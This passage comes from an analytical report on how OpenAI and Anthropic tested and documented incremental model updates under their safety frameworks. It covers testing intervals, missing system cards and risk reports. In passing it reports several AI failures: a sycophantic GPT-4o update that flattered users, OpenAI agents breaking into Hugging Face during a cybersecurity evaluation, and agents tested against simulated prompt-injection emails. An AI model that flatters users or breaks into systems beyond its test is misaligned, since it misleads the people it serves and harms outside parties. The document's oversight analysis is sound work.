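| Viral shell packaging | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| Protein function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.273 | 0.40 |
| Virus entry into cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.463 | 0.45 |
| Virus and plasmid evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.9 | 12.58 |

Astra is the most capable of the three models overall, but it ranked first on only one of the four tests, and the oldest model came closest to the threshold on the last test. Luna could therefore have scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on one of these tests despite being weaker at laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's conclusion is still probably right, because no model reached any of the thresholds and a small reversal in the ranking would not have changed that.

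New tools weaken the case for carrying over earlier test results. On a set of unpublished questions about practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI found a 7% uplift when o3 could browse the web, but none for o4-mini. In another biology test, the only version of either model to beat the median expert was a helpful-only o3 with browsing. OpenAI had adapted that test from published questions, so some of the gain may have come from finding answers online. Still, browsing affected two models released on the same day differently, so a developer can't safely assume that a tool will have no effect on one model because it had none on another.

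OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026 when it launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, and can work for long periods and delegate tasks to other agents. OpenAI relied on its existing results for the model and added tests of the new risks. In one test, it sent the agents 50,000 simulated emails, about a third of which were designed to trick them into unauthorized actions, and recorded no successful attacks.

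Reusing the cybersecurity classification was safe because OpenAI had already placed Astra at Critical, the highest level. Reusing the biology classification is less straightforward because Astra was below Critical there. To judge it, a reader would need to know whether the original biology tests gave the model similar tools and a similar amount of time.

New reinforcement learning is an even better reason to retest, since it changes the model itself. OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on an updated reasoning model trained on tasks in software engineering, research, medicine and computer use. It published a separate card for the model, evaluated it under the Preparedness Framework, and described it as "very capable in the cybersecurity domain". If OpenAI had instead reused the GPT-5.1 addendum's finding that those models had no plausible chance of reaching High, it would have misled readers about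 the new model.

A result can also be inherited through several updates. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol inherited its self-improvement finding from the July version, which has its own card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If a later update inherited the finding from August, the most recent test would still be the one from July, however much the small improvements since then had added up.

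### When there seems to be no card

A search for a card with the model's exact name can miss the relevant document. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna first appeared in the appendix that OpenAI added to the Astra card on September 22, 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists later updates to both models separately, while the document for GPT-6.1 Terra is an addendum to the Astra card. Before reporting that a card is missing, an outsider should check the developer's full list, the cards of related models and any change logs, and the report should give the date of the search.

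Sometimes a card exists but leaves out one of the models released with it. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 alongside a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, without explaining whether the results also applied to Pro. It may have been relying on the reasoning it later gave for GPT-5.5 Pro. Stating that reasoning takes only a sentence or two and lets outsiders challenge the assumption instead of guessing whether the developer made it.

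## OpenAI's updates from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6.1 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson explained that the model "is not a frontier model". The framework in force at the time probably still called for dangerous-capability tests on GPT-4.1, though it did not require OpenAI to publish the results. OpenAI's documentation has improved considerably since then, with a card or addendum published on the same day for most numbered releases since GPT-5. The remaining gaps mostly concern Pro versions, small variants and updates without a new number.

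### Which framework applied to GPT-4.1

The December 2023 beta of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applied to GPT-4.1. OpenAI dated version 2 April 15, the day after the model's release, and in the card for o3 and o4-mini, dated April 16, it called those models the first launch under version 2. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* wrongly described GPT-4.1 as the first model OpenAI had released since it changed how it tests for safety.

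OpenAI added to the confusion when CyberScoop asked about its policy. A spokesperson pointed to passages in the new framework, including one that limits the framework to deployments with a "plausible chance" of reaching an unaddressed threshold, but that passage was not in force on April 14. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 blog post in which OpenAI limited its safety-testing priorities to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". GPT-4.1 falls outside that limit, but the post sets out separate voluntary commitments and does not narrow the Preparedness Framework.

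### What the beta required

In the beta, OpenAI promised to run evaluations often enough to catch any "non-trivial capability change", including after training. It also committed to deploying only models that scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place. A model without a score can't meet that condition, so on a literal reading every deployed model needed an assessment. The *o3-mini System Card* repeated the condition in January 2025, so OpenAI still considered it current less than three months before releasing GPT-4.1.

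The best argument for an exemption rests on the word "frontier". When OpenAI introduced the beta version of its framework, it summarized its promise as covering "all our frontier models", in a passage that thezvi quoted at the time. But the framework's passage on evaluations contains no such limit, and the framework doesn't define a frontier model. OpenAI had also applied the label inconsistently, since it first described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" too, yet published a system card with capability evaluations for it.

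The other difficulty is the baseline. The beta specifies none, and OpenAI had assessed several models that could serve.

| Possible baseline | Assessment published | How GPT-4.1 compares | Were new tests due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Much better at coding and following instructions | Probably |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | A different kind of model, since o3-mini reasons at length | Unclear |
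| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Smaller and cheaper, so it probably used less training computation | Probably not under the 2x example |

GPT-4o is the most natural baseline for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI presented GPT-4.1 as an improvement on it. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports a gain of 21.4 percentage points over GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. OpenAI also claimed a gain of 10.5 points on a test of following instructions, and neither gain is trivial.

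The coding gain was also relevant to "model autonomy", a risk category that OpenAI tracked under the beta and that included the ability to do AI research. According to OpenAI, better coding and research engineering made o3-mini the first model to reach Medium in that category. A similar improvement in another model was a good reason to check the category again.

A rough calculation suggests that GPT-4.1 also exceeded the beta's example of a 2x increase in effective compute. It came out 11 months after GPT-4o. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15x a year, as assumed earlier for GPT-5, it grows about 12x in 11 months. GPT-4.1 would have passed 2x by improving at a little over a quarter of that pace on a logarithmic scale. Even if algorithms had not improved and computation alone grew 5x a year, just under half the frontier's pace would have been enough.

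This estimate is weaker if OpenAI built GPT-4.1 on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, which outsiders have debated, because a measure based on pretraining would then show little or no gain. But the 2x figure was only an example, and the promise to catch any non-trivial change would still apply to improvements from post-training.

OpenAI has a better case if GPT-4.5 is the baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* called that model the company's largest and reported no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than GPT-4.5 in every risk category, it had no new capability for the tests to detect. OpenAI would still have needed some evidence that GPT-4.1 was weaker, particularly in coding, which it advertised as the model's main strength.

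The beta probably required some dangerous-capability testing of GPT-4.1, although a short set of tests might have been enough. Version 2 came out one day after the release and probably would not have required any, so the finding depends heavily on the release date. The o3 card shows that o3, a generally stronger model, had not reached the High threshold in any tracked category, so OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that GPT-4.1 had no plausible chance of reaching it.

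### Whether OpenAI had to publish anything

The beta did not require a system card and mentioned system cards only in a list of safety processes that OpenAI already had. OpenAI promised to maintain a scorecard covering each risk category, send monthly reports to its leadership and board, and make decisions visible inside the company. It also promised independent audits of the scorecard, on a schedule that its own advisory group or leadership would set. None of these commitments gave the public a right to see the results.

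The next day, in its announcement of version 2, OpenAI publicly committed to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release". It listed six earlier releases for which it had done so, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.1 departed from this established practice. But the commitment came after GPT-4.1's release and again depends on what counts as a frontier model.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

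Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing. But he said, in remarks quoted by CyberScoop, that OpenAI should have been clearer about "having backed off this previous commitment". He thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. That standard is fair, and OpenAI did not meet it with GPT-4.1, because it defended the release with a rule it published the day after.

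Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at the security company SplxAI, thought OpenAI's distinction between frontier and fine-tuned models was consistent but did not match its marketing. He told CyberScoop that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as a sort of successor to GPT-4o and should have expected many businesses to switch. Wide use makes a model's ordinary failures more important, but it has less bearing on whether the model could cause a catastrophe, which was the risk the framework covered.

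When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, argued in a reply on X that it introduced no new modalities or ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. He said its safety considerations, though substantial, were therefore different from those of a frontier model. He added that it performed on par with GPT-4o in OpenAI's standard safety evaluations.

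Heidecke's reply is reassuring about the danger, because o3 had undergone the full assessment and GPT-4.1 was probably weaker at most of the relevant skills. But it does not address whether OpenAI ran the tests the beta called for. The public also could not have compared the two models on the day GPT-4.1 was released, because OpenAI published o3's results two days later.

### The Safety Evaluations Hub and later tests

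On May 14, 2025, 30 days after the API release, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying users. It also made GPT-4.1 mini the fallback for free users who had reached their GPT-4o limit. OpenAI wrote that both models "went through standard safety evaluations" and that detailed results were in its new Safety Evaluations Hub.

The Hub is a web page where OpenAI publishes safety scores for its models. System cards give results at launch, and OpenAI promised to update the Hub over time, as Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported. That makes it useful for models that change after release. It covers four subjects:

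- whether a model produces harmful content;
- whether jailbreaks work on it;
- how often it makes factual errors;
- whether it gives priority to the right instructions when they conflict.

None of these tests measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a protected network. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI describing the results as "one part" of its decisions about safety and deployment. The Hub therefore replaced some of the missing card, but not the part that concerned the Preparedness Framework. Outsiders can tell that OpenAI tested GPT-4.1's behavior, but not whether it also tested the model's dangerous capabilities.

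Outsiders ran their own tests in the meantime. SplxAI built a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security directives and ran it through more than 1,000 simulated cases. It found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, so it had a commercial interest in finding problems. It had also written the original instructions for GPT-4o. CyberScoop reports that when SplxAI started again with OpenAI's guidance for GPT-4.1, the results improved after four to five hours of work. The test is decent evidence that companies should check old instructions before using them with a new model, but it is not evidence of a dangerous capability.

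AiNews' *Tests Suggest OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o* describes other independent evaluations, including one of models fine-tuned on insecure code. The most thorough outside work came from Anthropic, which exchanged tests with OpenAI in the early summer of 2025. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, but saw some concerning behavior from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. They tested the models in simulated settings with some outside safeguards switched off, and mainly studied the models' tendencies rather than the limits of their abilities.

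These results complicate Heidecke's comparison with o3, because a model can be less capable than o3 and still be more willing to help with a harmful request. This makes o3's system card a poor guide to GPT-4.1's behavior. The results don't undermine his claim that GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4o, since Anthropic's testers had similar concerns about both models.

### The GPT-4o updates

OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly under the same name. The table lists the general updates in its release notes, but not new features such as voice and scheduled tasks.

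| Date | OpenAI's description | Framework in force |
|---|---|---|
| August 12, 2024 | Users tended to prefer it; "not a new frontier-class model" | Beta |
| September 3, 2024 | Better use of uploaded files and memory | Beta |
| November 20, 2024 | More natural writing and better use of files | Beta |
| January 29, 2025 | "A smarter model across the board", with newer training data | Beta |
| March 27, 2025 | Better at coding, science and following instructions | Beta |
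| April 25, 2025 | Better at science problems, and more proactive in conversation | Version 2 |

None of these entries mentions a dangerous-capability test. The January update is the hardest to reconcile with the beta framework. OpenAI extended the model's training data by seven months and reported gains in math, science and coding, which looks like a non-trivial capability change. OpenAI may have tested that version internally without disclosing it, as the beta allowed. It did publish an addendum to GPT-4o's card when it added image generation, so it was able to document a change it considered important enough.

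The update of April 25, 2025, made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI reverted it four days later. In a follow-up post on May 2, the company said it had shipped five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. It described the usual checks before such an update:

- automated tests of math, coding, chat and personality;
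- spot checks, in which experienced staff talk to the model;
- safety evaluations, mostly of direct harm by malicious users;
- trials with a small share of users, comparing the new version with the old one.

OpenAI tested for severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, only if it considered a model potentially frontier. This matters for reassessment because the company had to make that judgment before running the tests that could have shown the model was frontier. OpenAI also explained the lack of a system card for GPT-4.1 by saying the model was not frontier.

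The April update passed the automated tests, and users in the trial seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favorable test and trial results. It later concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the sycophancy. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

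Neither version of the framework directly covered sycophancy, a fault in behavior, so a full set of Preparedness tests would probably have missed it. The same problem could arise with dangerous capabilities. Testing each component of an update separately does not show their combined effect, so the final version needs its own tests.

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch even when its metrics looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy to its tests, let volunteers try some updates early, give spot checks more weight and announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models. OpenAI broke the last promise about a month later, when it deployed the o4-mini snapshot without announcing it in the release notes. In 2026, it was also late to disclose GPT-5.2's shorter thinking time.

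### The record since GPT-5

The next table covers the main releases from GPT-5 onward and some variants and unnumbered updates. "Rerun" means OpenAI reported new dangerous-capability tests of that version. The delay is the time from a version's release to the first document with safety results or conclusions about it.

| Release | Date | Document | Dangerous-capability tests | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
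| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | System card | Rerun | None |
| GPT-5 Instant update | October 3, 2025 | Addendum on sensitive conversations | None reported | 24 days |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | Addendum | Partly rerun, without scores; biology carried over | None |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19, 2025 | System card | Rerun | None |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | Update to the GPT-5 card | Rerun for Thinking; none reported for Pro | None |
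| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | System card | Rerun | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | February 12, 2026 | Statement in the launch post | Basic tests, without scores | None |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 5, 2026 | System card | Rerun | None |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | None of its own | None reported | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | System card | Rerun; mostly carried over to Pro | None |
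| GPT-5.5 Instant update | May 28, 2026 | Release note, then scores in the August addendum | None reported | Up to 70 days |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | System card | Rerun | None |
| GPT-5.6 update | August 6, 2026 | Addendum | Biology mostly rerun; cyber run on near-final versions; self-improvement carried over | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | System card | Rerun | None |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 2026 | Appendix to the Astra card, September 22 | Rerun, except Luna's Critical-level biology tests | None apparent |
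| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | None identified by November 24 | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI timed its disclosure best with GPT-5.6. It published one card on June 26, when it gave a small group of trusted partners a preview, and another on July 9 for the general release. Outsiders therefore had 13 days to read the first card before the general release. Both cards classified the model as High in biology and cybersecurity and below High in AI self-improvement.

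GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark is a smaller, faster version of GPT-5.3-Codex, the subject of the first allegation under SB 53. OpenAI announced that it had run basic tests of cyber and other capabilities and found no plausible chance that Spark would reach High in cybersecurity or biology. Version 2's exemption for cheap variants did not apply because OpenAI was treating the parent model as High, so it was right to run some tests. But OpenAI put Spark in a lower cybersecurity class than its parent without publishing the scores, so outsiders cannot check that decision.

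### Pro versions

GPT-5.4 Pro is the clearest gap among the major releases, because the system card released the same day covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. In a forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks. Mahajan made the same complaint about GPT-5.2 Pro and, in a later edit, traced the problem back to at least o3-pro.

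A missing card can't prove everything the title claims, but the post itself makes the claim only to the best of its authors' knowledge.

In June 2025, OpenAI explained that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to o3's system card. In the same release note, however, it reported that o3-pro consistently outperformed o3 on academic tests. If the extra computation makes a Pro version better at science and coding, it could also make it better at a dangerous task. That possibility matters more now than in 2025, when o3 was below the High threshold in every category. By GPT-5.5, OpenAI was at least testing the Pro version separately where it judged the difference could matter.

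### Updates without a new number

OpenAI often publishes only a paragraph of release notes for updates to ChatGPT's everyday models. It said the May 28, 2026, update to GPT-5.5 Instant made the model's answers shorter and more natural. Such a change probably doesn't affect dangerous capabilities, so the lack of new tests is not a serious concern in itself.

The August addendum includes content-safety scores for that update and another in June as comparison columns. Even a change of style can come with large changes in behavior. For example, the share of acceptable answers in challenging conversations involving gore rose from 0.604 for the original GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.797 after the May update. Readers who relied on the original card would have had the wrong figure for months.

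OpenAI also still releases some updates before resolving warnings from its tests. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, down from 0.967 for the model it replaced. OpenAI acknowledged that the drop was statistically significant but released the model because it had not seen more undesirable responses in trials with real users. In April 2025, it had also trusted good results from user trials over a warning from another check. Unlike in 2025, OpenAI disclosed the conflict on the day of the August 2026 release and promised to investigate it.

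### The missing document for GPT-6.1 Sol

The lack of a card for GPT-6.1 Sol is not yet enough to fault OpenAI. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI's deployment safety page showed its eight latest documents, including an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but nothing for GPT-6.1 Sol. The dated entries were all from October, so a September document could already have dropped off the list. OpenAI could also have covered the model in another card, as it did with GPT-6 Sol.

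OpenAI's main safety page has also become harder to search. ConductAtlas recorded a change that removed several links to system cards and added a "Load more" button. A fuller search could still find a document for GPT-6.1 Sol, which SB 53 may require if the model counts as new or substantially modified.

### Whether the documentation improved

The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 is comparable to GPT-4.1 because both improved an existing line of models without starting a new generation. OpenAI published content-safety scores for GPT-4.1 a month after release and nothing on its dangerous capabilities. It published biology and cybersecurity results for the August update on release day and explained why it skipped some tests. The GPT-5.1 addendum falls between the two, with a single paragraph on dangerous capabilities.

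California's SB 53 may explain part of the improvement since January 2026, but not all of it. OpenAI was already publishing same-day addenda in November 2025, before the law took effect. The models had also become more dangerous by OpenAI's own classification, which gave it more to report.

More documents do not necessarily mean better tests. thezvi called the testing in the GPT-5.5 card "pretty thin" and doubted that it would reveal new dangerous capabilities. A commenter replied that frequent small releases make each one feel only slightly better, so no single update causes alarm. The estimates for the GPT-5 series support the commenter's point, since no step came near 4x but the total probably exceeded it. GPT-5.6 was less gradual, despite its modest version number. In a review of its card, thezvi agreed with OpenAI that the new flagship was "a step function better" than GPT-5.5.

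OpenAI has become more open about the limits of its results. On September 9, 2026, six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the alignment section of the model's card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which evaluations it had constructed after training.

### The framework after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The following month, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. Version 2 of the framework probably still applied to GPT-6 Astra, but an outsider assessing GPT-6.1 Sol would first need to confirm whether a new version had taken effect.

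The incident exposed a weakness in any requirement triggered by release, because the agents did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them. Version 2 leaves most decisions about testing during development to OpenAI. A firmer rule for this testing would also cover incremental updates, which can gain new abilities in a few weeks of reinforcement learning.

The record since GPT-4.1 suggests that it would also help if OpenAI specified a baseline model for incremental updates, stated when a Pro version needs its own tests, and limited how many times it can carry a result forward. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that it will stop an update when it considers the risk serious enough. Outsiders learned of that decision because OpenAI disclosed it, although version 2 would have let the company keep it private.

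## Anthropic's updates and its record of meeting its own intervals

Anthropic has admitted to missing one testing deadline, by three days, in 2024. Outsiders know about it only because the company published a review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Release dates show no clear breach since then, and Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report on time. It is harder to judge whether each round of tests was thorough enough to count as the required assessment, and whether Anthropic correctly decided which updates needed one.

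### The 2024 self-review

Anthropic published the review in October 2024, together with version 2.0 of its policy. It listed four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval had ended.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation without updating the policy, which on one reading required an update.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques.
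- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the promised 6x safety buffer.

Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the first two, because the delay was short and Anthropic believed the new autonomy tasks better measured the intended skill, doing work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

The other two problems are more serious because they affect how far anyone could trust the results. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and a missing buffer leaves less room for that error. If both problems occurred in the same domain, a passing result there would have been weak evidence of safety. Anthropic did not disclose whether they did. It had recorded the missing techniques in an internal report and thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated the model's capabilities. It relied on observation and rough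 predictions instead of a designed buffer.

Anthropic responded to the late tests by doubling the interval to six months, "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Some readers objected that a year of experience should have made the rules firmer rather than looser. They pointed out that version 1.0 had set off one alarm if a model passed at least half of the autonomy tasks, while version 2.0 relied on a report that executives would approve. This criticism was partly overstated, since version 1.0 had not fully specified its tests either.

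The critics have a better case against the longer interval. A three-day delay does not justify adding three months to the interval, and a short grace period would have solved the problem. Anthropic's best defense is that version 2.0 made each assessment much larger. The company also claimed to have clarified an ambiguous definition of the interval, but the new text still did not specify what started the six months.

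Nobody outside Anthropic could have found the lapse from release dates. The company released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on June 20, 2024, and published the review 117 days later. At least one round of tests must have come due between those dates, without a major release to indicate it.

A similar lapse today might not become public. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises regular internal reviews but not to publish them. It says it "may" give public notice of a confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk, but a three-day delay would not involve one. The yearly outside review might find such a lapse, but only if the reviewers checked the testing schedule.

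### Releases under the numerical triggers

The next table compares Anthropic's releases with the time trigger, using release dates because the company rarely publishes the dates of its tests. The third column shows the time since the last model that clearly had a full assessment. The fourth shows the time since the last model for which Anthropic had reported any dangerous-capability tests. The limit was three months for the first row and six months for the others.

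| Release | Date | Days since last clearly full assessment | Days since last reported tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | 108 (Claude 3 Opus) | 108 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 22, 2024 | 232 (Claude 3 Opus) | 124 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 357 (Claude 3 Opus) | 125 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | 75 (Claude Opus 4) | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | 130 (Claude Opus 4) | 55 |
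| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 15, 2025 | 146 (Claude Opus 4) | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 186 (Claude Opus 4) | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 73 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 73 |

Four releases exceed the limit in the third column, but none exceeds six months in the fourth. Exceeding the limit in the third column means that the new model needed a full assessment, and there was a breach only if the model didn't get one.

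Anthropic stated in its addendum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the model had not reached the 4x effective compute threshold for a full evaluation, and that the company had run safety tests anyway. It did not address the rule's other requirement, an evaluation every three months however small the gain in compute. Three months from the release of Claude 3 Opus ended on June 4, 16 days before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, so an evaluation was due unless Anthropic had completed an unpublished round of tests in the meantime. The tests it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet may well have been enough, because version 1.0 let the company start with easy tests and stop if they showed no warning signs. But Anthropic presented them as voluntary, and a company can drop voluntary tests at any time.

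The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the least clear case. Anthropic released it a week after version 2.0 took effect, so it had probably planned the tests under version 1.0. Anthropic reported that it had evaluated the model for catastrophic risks and that the AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) safeguards, which are less strict than ASL-3, were still appropriate. Government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain also tested the model before release. If the June tests counted as a full assessment, Anthropic was well within the six-month limit. Otherwise, the limit had expired in early September and the upgrade needed its own comprehensive assessment. The October 2024 page supports the first reading, since Anthropic listed both Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet there as past capability assessments.

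Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet met the requirement for a full assessment, whichever earlier model is the baseline. Anthropic tested several snapshots during training, including versions that rarely refuse requests and the final release model. It kept the model at ASL-2 but warned that the next one might well need ASL-3. Anthropic also fully assessed Claude Opus 4, released on May 22, 2025, which became the first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

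Opus 4.1 is the best example of how the exemption for small updates should work. Anthropic's addendum set out both triggers and stated that the model met neither relative to Opus 4. Anthropic still ran some tests voluntarily. Anyone can check the time trigger from the release dates, which were only 75 days apart. The compute trigger depends on Anthropic's own measurements, although a point release so soon after Opus 4 was unlikely to reach the 4x threshold.

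Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also arrived within six months of Opus 4, so time alone did not require a full assessment of either. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 and Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2. The Haiku decision needed stronger evidence because lower safeguards depend on showing that a model falls short of the threshold, while strict safeguards are safe even if testing was thin. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if comprehensive testing could not show otherwise. The exemption from testing did not address cases where a new model would have weaker safeguards than the baseline.

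Anthropic released Opus 4.5 six months and two days after Opus 4. It had finished testing Opus 4 before that model's release, so the deadline would be earlier if counted from those tests. The time trigger therefore required a comprehensive assessment of Opus 4.5, unless the tests of Sonnet 4.5 had already restarted the six-month period. Anthropic evaluated Opus 4.5 against its capability thresholds and reported the results in a full system card, so it appears to have done what the rule required.

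Anthropic's framework never set a threshold for hacking skills, so the table can't show whether the company retested them on time. Version 2.2 put cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities for "ongoing assessment". Anthropic promised to test those capabilities before or after deployment and hoped to publish updates about every six months. An update that improved a model only at hacking could therefore have been released before any cyber tests.

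### The sabotage report on Opus 4.6

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised sabotage reports for clearly stronger models, whether or not they crossed AI R&D-4, one of its thresholds for automated AI research. It made the promise because it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached that threshold. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own harmful goals.

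Anthropic released its next flagship model, Opus 4.6, on February 5, 2026, and concluded that it had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It kept its promise to write a report, and published an "external-facing version" five days after the release. That version may not include all of Anthropic's reasoning.

This arrangement was better than a threshold alone. If Anthropic had waited until it was sure that a model could replace a junior researcher, the public might have received nothing while the company's doubts grew. But the promise covered only sabotage, so it did not guarantee new tests of other capabilities, such as biological skills. There was also little time to see whether it worked, because Version 3.0 replaced the old policy two weeks later and made the danger of misaligned models one of the subjects of the new Risk Reports.

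### Risk Reports since February 2026

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, alongside version 3.0. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the second report to August 14.

| Risk Report | Published | Covers models up to | Days since the last report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | February 24, 2026 | Publication | None |
| Second | August 14, 2026 | July 15, 2026 | 171 |
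| Third | Due by February 14, 2027 | Up to 30 days before publication | Not yet known |

The six-month limit for the second report ran until August 24, and Anthropic met it with ten days to spare. It also used the full 30-day allowance it had introduced a week before the coverage date. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but is now quite long.

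According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the coverage date for the August Risk Report, so the report did not have to include it. Opus 5 came out in late July, and the next report isn't due until mid-February 2027. Anthropic could therefore keep to its schedule and still leave the model out of its Risk Reports for more than six months after release.

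The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the section on misalignment concentrates on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", while all the others share a subsection of about one page. The policy permits this grouping, which makes sense if the other models are weaker. But readers will learn more about a particular point release from its system card.

The main advantage of a fixed schedule is that a developer can detect changes in risk that are unrelated to a new release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. A rule that required a new analysis only for more capable models could have left the old rating in place.

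According to The Next Web, Anthropic also admitted in the August report that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while the bioweapon filters were off. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, including such filters, in May 2025. If these were the filters involved, the eleven months fell between then and August 2026 and must have included February 24, the day of the first Risk Report. Anthropic would then have published that report on time while one of its safeguards was partly switched off. As in 2024, the public learned of the problem from the company.

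METR has since examined part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. The review is a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning about misalignment, but it did not examine whether the company had retested each update.

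### Models released between reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic has had to produce a separate analysis of any public model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. The next table applies this rule to the main updates.

| Release | Date | Strongest model for comparison | Did Anthropic owe an analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Only if it judged the gain significant |
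| Opus 4.8 | By early June 2026 | Opus 4.6 before May 26, Mythos Preview from then on | Depends on the exact date |
| Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | Mythos Preview | Possibly |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | Model 2, analyzed in the August Risk Report | Possibly, and it published one |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Probably not, but it published one |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Late September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Almost certainly not |

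The release of Opus 4.7 shows why Anthropic changed the baseline in version 3.3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. A separate Anthropic assessment rated the risk of misalignment as very low, but higher than before. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 later that month. The rule then in force compared Opus 4.7 with the models in the February Risk Report, so Anthropic could have owed an analysis of it even though it had just analyzed a stronger model. From May 26, the baseline included Mythos Preview.

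Whether Opus 4.7 met the rule in force at the time depends on whether its system card includes a comparison with the February report's conclusions. A general statement that the model was weaker than Mythos Preview would be reassuring about the danger but would not strictly satisfy that rule.

Fable 5.1 is easier to judge. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company calls the underlying model its most capable to date and covers all three of the relevant risks:

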